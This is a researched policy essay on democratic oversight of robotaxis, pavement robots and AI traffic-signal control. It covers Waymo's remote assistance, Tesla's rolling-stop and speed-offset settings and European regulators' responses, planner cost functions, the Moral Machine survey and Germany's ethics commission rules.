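# Democratic oversight of driverless cars, robot assistants and AI traffic control

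## What are these systems, and what would democratic oversight of them mean?

Software now does work on streets and in buildings that only people used to do, such as driving taxis, steering delivery robots along pavements and setting the length of green lights. The rules it follows affect other people's safety, time and convenience by determining, for example, how much room a car leaves a cyclist or how long a pedestrian waits to cross. Democratic oversight means that the public sets, checks and can change these rules, either directly or through elected bodies and the agencies answerable to them. Governments have overseen drivers, railways and airlines in this way for generations. For the newer machines, company engineers set many of the rules in software that few outsiders can examine.

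### Three systems and their owners

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving, within stated limits, without a human driver. Cameras, radar and, in most fleets, laser scanners feed software that identifies the objects around the car, predicts where each will go, picks a path, and steers and brakes along it, repeating the cycle many times a second. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 4 no one needs to watch as long as the car stays within its operating limits, which are the roads, speeds, weather and hours that its maker designed it for and the authorities allow. *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (Stilgoe and Mladenović, 2022) observed that developers advertise the level more readily than the limits. The limits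 are far more useful to a resident who wants to know what the car can safely do on a given street.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading American operator. By November 2026 it ran in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to figures relayed in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. FutureSearch noted that the company was still quoting "over half a million" in mid-November. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used more exact state data to put the September total for California alone at about 357,000 rides a week. A June recall of 3,800 vehicles, reported in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing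 all freeway rides*, gives a rough idea of the fleet's size.

The other American services are much smaller. Mass Transit reported in October that Tesla's Cybercab was only in Austin and Amazon's Zoox was in Las Vegas and San Francisco. China has fleets on Waymo's scale. Baidu (2026) reported that its Apollo Go service covered 30 cities, including places such as London where it only tests, and drove 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to the company's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Both companies were reporting to investors, and these figures do not measure ridership.

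Robot assistants are mobile robots that do delivery, guiding, security, cleaning or care work in places they share with people. Starship Technologies has run one of the best-known fleets in the English town of Milton Keynes since 2018. Its six-wheeled robots, about knee high, carry groceries along the pavement at walking pace, and customers open the lid with a phone. Most of the people the robots meet are not customers. They may be walking a dog, pushing a pram or using a wheelchair on a pavement wide enough for only one.

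Adaptive signal control is software that changes traffic-light timings in response to measured traffic. London has long used a British system called SCOOT. Detectors in the road register approaching vehicles, and the software estimates the queue at each stop line. Shortly before the lights change, it computes whether changing them a few seconds earlier or later would lower a weighted total of delay and stops. The weights determine whose delay counts for how much, so setting them is a policy choice. The system affects how long everyone waits to cross the roads it controls, although they never signed up to use it.

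Ownership determines whom the public can hold to account. Robotaxi fleets are privately owned but run on roads that taxpayers built. According to Hubbard's figures, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 took up road space with no rider aboard. Pavement robots are also privately owned, and their owners have contracts with customers but not with bystanders. Traffic signals belong to the public, and residents can complain about them to an elected mayor or council. But the authority usually buys the software from a vendor, and if the contract keeps the code confidential, officials may be unable to explain why a junction favours one road over another.

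### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still depend on people. When an automated driving system meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a question and camera images to a human agent in an office. The agent answers or suggests a way round, and the software follows or rejects the advice. Waymo says that its agents neither watch cars continuously nor drive them. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents worldwide are on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a Waymo response team in the United States can move a stopped car remotely. Tesla, by contrast, told Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat,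 that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to say how often their remote agents step in, and all seven gave assurances that the software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Without the figures the companies withheld, we cannot tell from this one case how often the safeguard fails.

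A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the service relies on these agents. It knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software asks an agent to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the reply. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded the usual volume and replies slowed. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm, and accepted that cars waiting at dark junctions had added to the congestion. It also said that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and that over 96 per cent of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

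Critics question whether "advice" is the right word. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argued that a car might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds it waits for a human, and as Level 4 afterwards. If the agent is briefly part of the driving, then driver's licences, working hours and training become matters for public rules, rather than the staffing decisions they are under Waymo's description.

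### Safety and accountability

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A system can be safe without accountability. A fleet could crash far less often than human drivers do while its owner published nothing, answered no questions and could change the cars' behaviour overnight. People would be safer on the road but would have no say over how the cars behaved. Waymo is more accountable than that, since it must report crashes to the federal government. Still, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites the company's claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, while *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that the operating reports California makes public are "highly redacted" at the operators' request.

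A system can be accountable and still unsafe. Human driving is subject to licences, police, courts and compulsory insurance, yet nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024. Safety and accountability do affect each other, because outsiders cannot test a safety claim without data, and a regulator can act on a particular danger whatever the overall safety record. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's regulator did so in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Even so, an argument that driverless cars save lives does not settle who should decide how they drive.

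### From voters to software

The political scientist Kaare Strøm described parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation in which voters hand power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials, with each accountable to the one before. Driverless cars add a company and its software to the end of this chain.

In California, a voter who dislikes how driverless cars behave near a school is five steps removed from the code that controls them. Voters elect a legislature and a governor. The legislature has given the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authority over driving permits and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose members the governor appoints, authority over passenger services. It also writes some rules itself. One that took effect in July 2026 requires makers of driverless cars to keep a telephone line open for emergency services, according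 to a California Legislature bill analysis. The CPUC's commissioners set the conditions for paid driverless rides in 2020, and their staff apply them. On 14 August 2026, staff approved by letter a filing that Waymo had made in January (CPUC, 2026), and the territory on which Waymo reports has since grown from five counties to 18. Inside the company, engineers write and train what the industry calls a "driving policy", a term that Stilgoe and Mladenović point out refers to rules developers have written for themselves.

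The chain can break at any of these steps. Sometimes it leaves out the people most affected. Some San Diego officials objected to Waymo's arrival and had to ask the state for more authority over it. Sometimes a rule is tied to the wrong category. Tesla's California rides run on the same kind of permit as a limousine firm's, because the state does not class them as a driverless service. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explained that none of the robotaxi reporting rules therefore apply to them. On some matters, nobody has delegated any authority. No federal standard limits the delay on the link between a car and its remote agent, so each company has in effect chosen its own limit, and the average delays that companies gave Markey's office ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

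Decisions also pass to lower-level officials. In its January filing, Waymo asked the CPUC to let staff restore most suspended permits without a commissioners' vote. It also opposed a requirement to publish later changes to its operating limits, arguing that the DMV already posts a description. Both requests would save time, and the first would move a contested decision one step further from anyone voters can remove.

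The last link, between a company and its own software, is the hardest to examine. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Stilgoe and Mladenović trace her death to choices managers and engineers made about what level of safety was acceptable, including how to balance false alarms against missed hazards. Some balance was necessary, because a car that brakes for every shadow is useless and ignoring too many possible hazards will kill somebody. Uber's staff chose that balance without the involvement of any elected body.

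### Bovens's definition and five questions

In 2007 the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed what has become the standard account of accountability. He defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning the person or body to which it answers. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that posts data on its website is transparent, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense unless somebody can question it and act on the answers. Prior permission is not enough either, because accountability looks back at conduct. Bovens also discussed the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding the responsible actor when many people contributed to a result. The school-bus case is an example, since a remote agent, a software team and the managers who set the procedure all had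 a part in it.

Three questions follow directly from the definition: who must report, who judges and what consequence follows. A forum also needs a standard to judge by, and in a democracy the public must be able to revise that standard, which adds a question at each end:

- Who sets the rule?
- Who must report, and what?
- Who judges the conduct?
- What consequence follows?
- How can the rule be changed, and by whom?

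Markey's inquiry and the aftermath of the San Francisco blackout differ on these questions. A single senator cannot compel a reply to his letters, so the companies withheld the number that mattered most to him. Markey criticised them publicly and asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate, leaving any consequences to others. When a CPUC judge asked about the blackout, Waymo at first claimed that its count of stopped cars was confidential, then released it while reserving the right to keep such data secret in future. The CPUC controls Waymo's permission to charge for rides, so Waymo has more reason to answer its questions than a senator's. The CPUC's reporting rules have also provided some of the information Markey could not get. Using California's data, Hubbard found a total of 161,824 remote-assistance stops between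 July and September, about four for every 100 rides.

### Who wins, who loses, who decides, who pays

A rule can pass all five tests and still be unfair. A city might openly adopt, publish, enforce and review a signal-timing rule that keeps pedestrians waiting for the benefit of commuters. Stilgoe and Mladenović offer questions that expose this unfairness: who wins, who loses, who decides and who pays? They ask these instead of the question that dominated early debate, whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. A technology executive told one of them in 2018 that regulation came down to "do we kill the nun or the baby?" They object that this treats the rules inside the car as the ones that matter and ignores the rules that govern the car from outside. It also hides how risk is distributed. American roads have become safer for drivers since 2000 and more dangerous for pedestrians,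 and driverless cars could likewise reduce total casualties while changing who the casualties are.

People disagree about how far public control should reach. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that holding developers to account is not enough, because experts in standards bodies and professional circles will already have made the important choices. He distinguishes "weak" from "strong" democratic control. The weak form covers only the state's own use of AI and requires openness, a legal basis and a supervisor independent of the executive, which fits traffic signals well. Under the strong form, citizens would also decide whether private systems should be used at all in a given area of life, so their control would extend to robotaxis and pavement robots.

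Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers three objections to democratic control. The first is that it stifles innovation. He replies that states have balanced technical progress against other goods before, and that the public need not guide every technical decision. The second is that new bodies would lack knowledge or undercut parliaments and courts. He replies that competing experts can inform these bodies and a statute can give them a mandate. The third is that owners may do as they like with their property. He replies that AI systems often depend on public subsidy and shared work. This last reply is strongest for machines on public roads, because their owners need public property to use them. The reply on innovation is weaker here than in most fields. If driverless cars prevent as many serious crashes as Waymo claims, more people would die with each month of delay, and a public that chose to wait would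 have to defend that choice to the people hurt in the meantime.

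## Who decides now how a driverless car behaves?

The company that builds a driverless car mostly decides how it behaves. The law sets limits, such as maximum speeds, but does not specify how much room to give a cyclist, how long to wait behind a parked van, or how likely it must be that a shape is a person before the car brakes hard. The company's engineers decide these things when they set the weights in a planning formula and the thresholds for braking, select the recorded driving from which the software learns, and choose which settings to offer owners or passengers.

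### Speed on a street with parked cars

In a conventional design, the planning software generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, gives each one a score and steers the car along the path with the lowest. The scoring formula is its objective function, which engineers usually call a cost function. A simple version looks like this:

cost = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort

The weights, w₁ to w₃, determine how much of one thing the car will give up for another. If an engineer doubles the weight on delay, the car will pass cyclists faster or pull out sooner at a junction. The choice of weights therefore implies how much danger to a cyclist a saved minute is worth, even if the engineer never considered the question.

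On a 200-metre street with parked cars on both sides, a child could step out between two of them. If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 19.5 metres to stop from 30 mph (6.7 metres before it starts braking and 12.8 metres while braking) and about 10.2 metres from 20 mph (4.5 plus 5.7). Driving the street at 20 mph takes 7.5 seconds longer than at 30 mph. If a child steps out 10.2 metres ahead, the car doing 20 mph stops just in time, and the car doing 30 mph hits the child at nearly 26 mph.

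Whoever picks the speed therefore decides how much delay to accept to reduce risk. If 1,000 cars a day use the street, driving at 20 mph instead of 30 adds about two hours a day to their passengers' total travel time, or 760 hours a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the lower speed would spare one child a serious injury every ten years. A company that chose 30 mph would have valued saving its passengers 7,600 hours above preventing that injury. A company with millions of miles of logs may be able to estimate better than anyone how many injuries the lower speed prevents, but whether the trade is acceptable is not a factual question.

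Councils already partly decide how a driverless car behaves when they set speed limits. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) point out in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that speed limits and rules on safe distances implicitly weigh acceptable risk against the flow of traffic. But a limit sets only the maximum speed. On a 30 mph street, the car's software may choose any speed below 30, and residents have no way to learn how much weight it gave to risk and to traffic flow.

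### Thresholds, and the time to be sure

Braking involves a similar trade-off. The car's software estimates the probability, p, that the object ahead is a person. Braking for nothing does some harm, F, because it jolts the passengers and may cause a rear-end collision. Failing to brake for a person does far more harm, M. Expected harm is lowest if the car brakes whenever p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If engineers treat a missed person as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the car should brake when p is above about 0.1 per cent. If they treat it as 100 times worse, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent, and the car will drive on in some cases where it would have braked at the lower threshold.

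Someone also chose the half-second reaction time in the street example. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) describe a driverless car as a network of separate sensors that may disagree about what is in the road, and reconciling them takes time. They argue that no system can be both as fast and as accurate as possible, where "speed" means how quickly the system reaches a decision, not how quickly the car drives. Social media sites favour speed, so comments sometimes appear in the wrong order, while cash machines favour accuracy and make customers wait.

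The right balance between checking carefully and reacting quickly depends on where a car is. On an empty country road, the car can take time to check whether a distant shape is a pedestrian, but in a busy city an extra half second could be catastrophic. On the 200-metre street, that half second would add 6.7 metres to the stopping distance at 30 mph and 4.5 metres at 20 mph.

Cooper and Levy's main case is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. By their account, the car's sensors gave conflicting information for more than six seconds, and the software had no adequate way to handle the conflict. No other cars were on the road, so the car could probably have slowed down safely in the meantime. They acknowledge that the crash had other causes, including an inattentive backup driver.

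Cooper and Levy argue that when policymakers treat this balance as a technical detail, it drops out of public debate, and manufacturers turn the law's general demand for safety into specific numbers without public input. This is easy in the United States, because manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA's strongest power is to order recalls afterwards. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a car strikes the balance, so that regulators can set standards in advance and find out what went wrong after a crash.

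In 2022 they could cite no such tool for cars, only a Facebook system for catching accuracy errors in its own network. Their argument also implies that a single legal number would be wrong in many places if the right balance changes with the road, the light and the weather. A regulator could still make each company disclose and defend the balance it uses on each kind of road.

### Driving that nobody wrote down

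Officials can at least read hand-written driving rules, but newer systems learn much of their driving from examples. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images into steering and braking. Engineers train it by adjusting its millions of internal numbers until its driving resembles recorded human driving or scores well in simulation. None of those numbers represents the distance to leave a cyclist. If the recorded drivers tended to roll through stop signs, the network will tend to do the same, although nobody wrote a rule permitting it. Tesla has moved in this direction. According to a company release note reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), navigation and routing had also moved into the neural network.

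People at the company still decide whose driving to record, which clips to discard and which behaviour to penalise in training. But outsiders can only infer those choices from how the cars behave over many trips, and retraining can change several behaviours at once, some of them unintentionally.

Even regular users struggle to work out what the software will do. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of them Tesla drivers. The owners had developed their own theories but had little information to check them against. One believed that the car would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones, and another that it stopped working on empty prairie roads because there was too little for it to detect. The sample is small and mostly male, and some of the owners were recruited from online forums, so the study cannot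 show how common such beliefs are. It does illustrate an odd arrangement in which drivers supply the manufacturer with data but have no say in the design.

### Obeying the law or driving as safely as possible

*How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 article by two Carnegie Mellon philosophers in *Issues in Science and Technology*, observes that engineers can build a car that always drives as safely as possible or one that always obeys the law, but not one that always does both. When everyone else is speeding, for example, keeping to the limit may be more dangerous. The philosophers thought either priority was defensible, and argued that the developer must choose because the technology does not settle the matter.

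Some exceptions are uncontroversial. Cooper and Levy mention crossing a double line to get round a broken-down vehicle, and note that NHTSA has accepted the need for such flexibility. It is harder to decide how far the exceptions should go. Passing a stranded lorry avoids a danger, and keeping pace with fast motorway traffic may too. Rolling past a stop sign at a quiet junction saves the people in the car a few seconds, while the added risk falls mostly on anyone the sensors have missed.

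### Tesla's rolling stops and driving profiles

Tesla programmed some of its cars to roll through stop signs. The feature was part of a test version of Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla told the regulator that a car would pass through an all-way stop without stopping if seven conditions held. The owner had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Owners enabled the function by choosing a driving profile called "Average" or "Assertive", according to The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through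 stop signs*. "Assertive" also made the car follow others more closely and change lanes more often, according to CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature*.

Tesla released the function to a limited group of owners in October 2020. The company met NHTSA about it nearly 15 months later, on 10 and 19 January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable the function through a software update, in a recall covering 53,822 cars. It knew of no crash that the function had caused. Public oversight worked here, though late, and it helped that the function followed an explicit rule with seven conditions that an official could read and object to.

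Assertive profiles have since returned. In October 2025 Tesla released one called "Mad Max". Thubron's *Tesla brings back Mad Max Full Self-Driving mode that ignores speed limits* reported that within a day people had seen cars using it roll through stop signs and drive more than 15 mph over the limit. Outsiders could not tell whether the rolling stops came from a written rule, a learned habit or an error. The name dates from 2018, when Tesla tested an earlier version. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2019 that making progress in heavy traffic could mean accepting some chance of a minor collision, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Company leaders seldom state a trade-off between time and risk so openly.

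Carrier Management (2025) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile and said the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Earlier that month, the agency had opened a wider investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). It covered 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Most commonly, cars had run red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. The investigators wanted to know whether the software made these moves too abruptly for a driver to step in. The case was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek.

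It is hard to hold drivers responsible for a setting they cannot see. One owner complained that an update had removed the option to cap the car's speed and that each profile's limits were "invisible to me as the driver", according to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695535* (2025). One complaint is weak evidence about the whole fleet, but a 2026 release note on Teslascope confirms that the software sets the speed based on the chosen profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, while the driver remains responsible.

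A Tesla robotaxi has no supervising driver to take the blame. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that these cars, about 1,000 in all, exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The evidence so far is the petition and three videos, and no crashes have been reported.

### Europe's argument over a percentage

In Europe the same dispute is over how far a car may exceed the speed limit. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. European owners do not get the five American profiles, which run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". According to Claims Journal (2026), they got a "Speed Offset", which let the driver set the car to exceed the limit by a chosen percentage, and a "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic. The offset went up to 50 per cent, so a car could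 travel at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Under the braking assumptions used above, that raises the stopping distance from 9.1 to 17.4 metres.

The Swedish Transport Administration wanted the offset removed. It warned that letting automated systems systematically exceed the speed limit would undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation, GoAuto (2026) reported. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, argued that the offset broke a United Nations regulation that bars such systems from letting the driver set a default above the limit.

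Germany bargained with Tesla for a cap of 10 per cent. On 3 November RDW approved that cap and a reset to zero each time the car starts, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reported. RDW allowed a margin on the grounds that safety and traffic flow sometimes require one. Sweden still wants no margin, according to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Officials answerable to elected ministers have thus changed a value in a company's software, though the EU committee that will decide on the system debates in private.

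Capping the setting does not guarantee that the car keeps to the limit. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla for about 400 kilometres with the offset at zero and the contextual speed function off. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h road, and its peak speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*. In several cases the software read the 30 sign correctly, then displayed the limit as 50 and drove accordingly.

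The test covered one car over three dry days and was run by a safety advocacy group, which also found the car careful and courteous around pedestrians. Tesla had published a study saying that its cars do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). But on a street where most people speed, matching the traffic means that speeding drivers decide how fast the car goes.

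### A planner with its values written down

Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a planner whose values are explicit. For every possible path, it estimates each road user's chance of a collision and the likely harm on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two to get a risk. The harm estimate comes from a statistical model of American crash records and depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex. The planner rejects any path that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" as long as a safer one exists, so the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. If no path is acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

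Among the acceptable paths, it adds the costs of risk, comfort and mobility. The risk part combines four principles:

risk cost = a × average risk + b × inequality + c × worst harm − a × responsibility

Average risk is the mean across all road users. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. Worst harm is the most severe injury that could result, however unlikely. This idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The responsibility term discounts part of the risk to people who create the danger themselves, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never all of it. The term always assigns motor vehicles a little responsibility because they bring more danger to the road.

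In an invented example, one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.04 and the passenger none, while another gives the cyclist 0.025 and the passenger 0.02. The first path has the lower average risk, 0.02 against 0.0225, but spreads it far less equally. If only average risk (weighted by a) and equality (weighted by b) count, the planner will choose the first path when b is less than a fourteenth of a, and the second when b is larger. Near that threshold, a small increase in b moves risk from the cyclist to the passenger.

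Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, their planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put much less on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In simulated collisions, however, their planner and the selfish one did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

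A regulator could require companies to file weights like these and report every change. It could set the maximum acceptable risk by law, much as a council sets a speed limit, and test each company's planner on the same scenarios to see who bears the risk. After a crash, investigators could recalculate the options and check whether the car had followed its stated priorities.

The weights would not be enough, however, because their effect depends on the predictions and the harm model to which they apply. A company could file admirable weights while underestimating how often children step out from behind parked cars. An end-to-end network has no such weights to file, so a regulator would have to set limits on behaviour that it can measure, such as speed past parked cars or the gap left for cyclists.

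Geisslinger and colleagues did not choose final weights. They call for "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users" and, citing a worldwide survey about crash dilemmas called the Moral Machine, suggest that cultures may need different settings. They also call individual users' choice an important requirement, which is hard to reconcile with such a consensus. They write that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. Passengers who could adjust the weights would tend to shift risk to people outside the car, as Tesla owners do when they pick a faster profile.

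### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to keep making these choices themselves. They know the system best. An official who raised one weight to protect pedestrians might make the car brake so often that other vehicles hit it. Companies can also correct mistakes quickly. Tesla, for example, removed rolling stops from 53,822 cars with a software update, without calling them into workshops.

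Developers can also argue that they are already held liable for what their cars do. In 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable for a crash in which a Model S ran a stop sign and killed a pedestrian, according to newmobility.news' *Tesla’s FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (2026), and Thubron put the damages at $243 million. Insurers can charge more for cars that crash often, and customers can choose another company. Even Cooper and Levy, who want more regulation, say manufacturers' legal duty of care encouraged seat belts and airbags. If a company had to pay the full cost of every injury on the 200-metre street, it would have a financial reason to look for a sensible speed without an official choosing one.

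These pressures mainly affect the number of crashes and have much less effect on who is exposed to risk. The Florida jury reached its verdict six years after the crash, and it judged that crash rather than the priorities built into the software. With Level 2 systems, the driver can bear much of the liability. Customers sit inside the car, so competition rewards shorter trips and better protection for passengers. The law also works poorly when a company hides what it knows. Cooper and Levy cite General Motors, which concealed a faulty ignition switch for ten years while at least 124 people died.

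Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them work out how a car can meet a given level of risk, which a regulator would probably do badly. But that knowledge gives them no more right than anyone else to decide how much danger a child should face to save a passenger 7.5 seconds.

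## Can public opinion supply the values?

If engineers have no special right to decide how much danger a child should face, the obvious alternative is to ask the public. Researchers have collected millions of opinions online, a German minister appointed a commission of experts, and the British government has brought small groups together to discuss driverless cars at length. These exercises differ in who took part, what the participants could decide, and whether any rule or machine changed afterwards.

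### Forty million answers

In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked what it should do. In each dilemma, the car would kill one of two groups of one to five characters. In one, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possibilities.

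*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by visitors to a site that asked whom a car should spare. The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the victims were people or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Because the site mixed these factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one, averaged over the others. Visitors most strongly favoured people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so visitors choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four.

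These preferences varied in strength by region. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a "Southern" one, mostly Latin America and places with French influence. Respondents from countries with high economic inequality were more likely to save characters of high social status, and those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally. A carmaker that used one worldwide average would therefore go against the preferences of many people living around its cars, while using national averages would reproduce national prejudices.

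The forty million decisions came from website visitors who chose to take part. Awad and colleagues say that their sample need not match any country's population and probably resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. More answers from the same kind of visitor would not make the sample more representative. The website also told visitors with certainty who each character was and who would die, whereas a real car can only estimate these things.

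### A third answer

The Moral Machine website never let visitors say that a characteristic should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can. They randomly assigned about 2,350 people, from samples that roughly matched the British and American populations, to one of two questionnaires. When the questionnaire forced a choice, as the website did, 87.7 per cent of respondents chose to save women over men. When it also let them choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so.

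In a follow-up with 843 Americans, the third option was reworded to say explicitly that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), though 53.1 per cent wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white victims. The answers might well reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

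*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by the Moral Machine's creators, points out that the original question used the word "kill" in its first two options but not in the third, which made equal treatment look harmless. When the follow-up mentioned killing there too, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The paper also cites unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to set how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. These visitors still favoured the young, the larger group and people crossing legally, but they moved to equal treatment on social status, where their earlier choices had favoured the rich.

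The slider data are weaker than their volume suggests. Each slider started at the website's estimate of that visitor's preference, which may have anchored the answer, and the visitors were the same self-selected group. Still, both teams found that people who are asked directly do not want a car to consider status. Their findings differ on age: about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, but most slider users did not. The answer here depends on the form of the question, so whoever writes the questionnaire helps make the decision.

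### The German commission and the law that followed

In 2016 Germany's federal transport minister appointed a committee of 14 people under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of the federation of consumer organisations and the president of the country's largest motoring club. Two were senior managers at Daimler and Volkswagen. The committee had no seats for ordinary citizens, nobody on it came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists, and only one member was a woman.

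BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the commission's 20 rules. The first duty is to avoid dilemmas by driving defensively and limiting cars to conditions they can handle. If harm is unavoidable, the car must sacrifice property or animals to protect people. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also says that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. Commission member Christoph Lütge answered a question about whether a car should hit a child or an older person in a university interview headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" (TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*).

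Rule 9 prohibits setting victims off against one another, yet says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these statements is to distinguish choices by when they are made. A general rule adopted before anyone knows who will be in danger can lower everyone's risk, whereas a car that compares the number of possible victims at the moment of a crash selects particular people to die. The commission did not think engineers could program such choices in a way that was beyond ethical dispute, and it suggested that an independent public agency study real cases.

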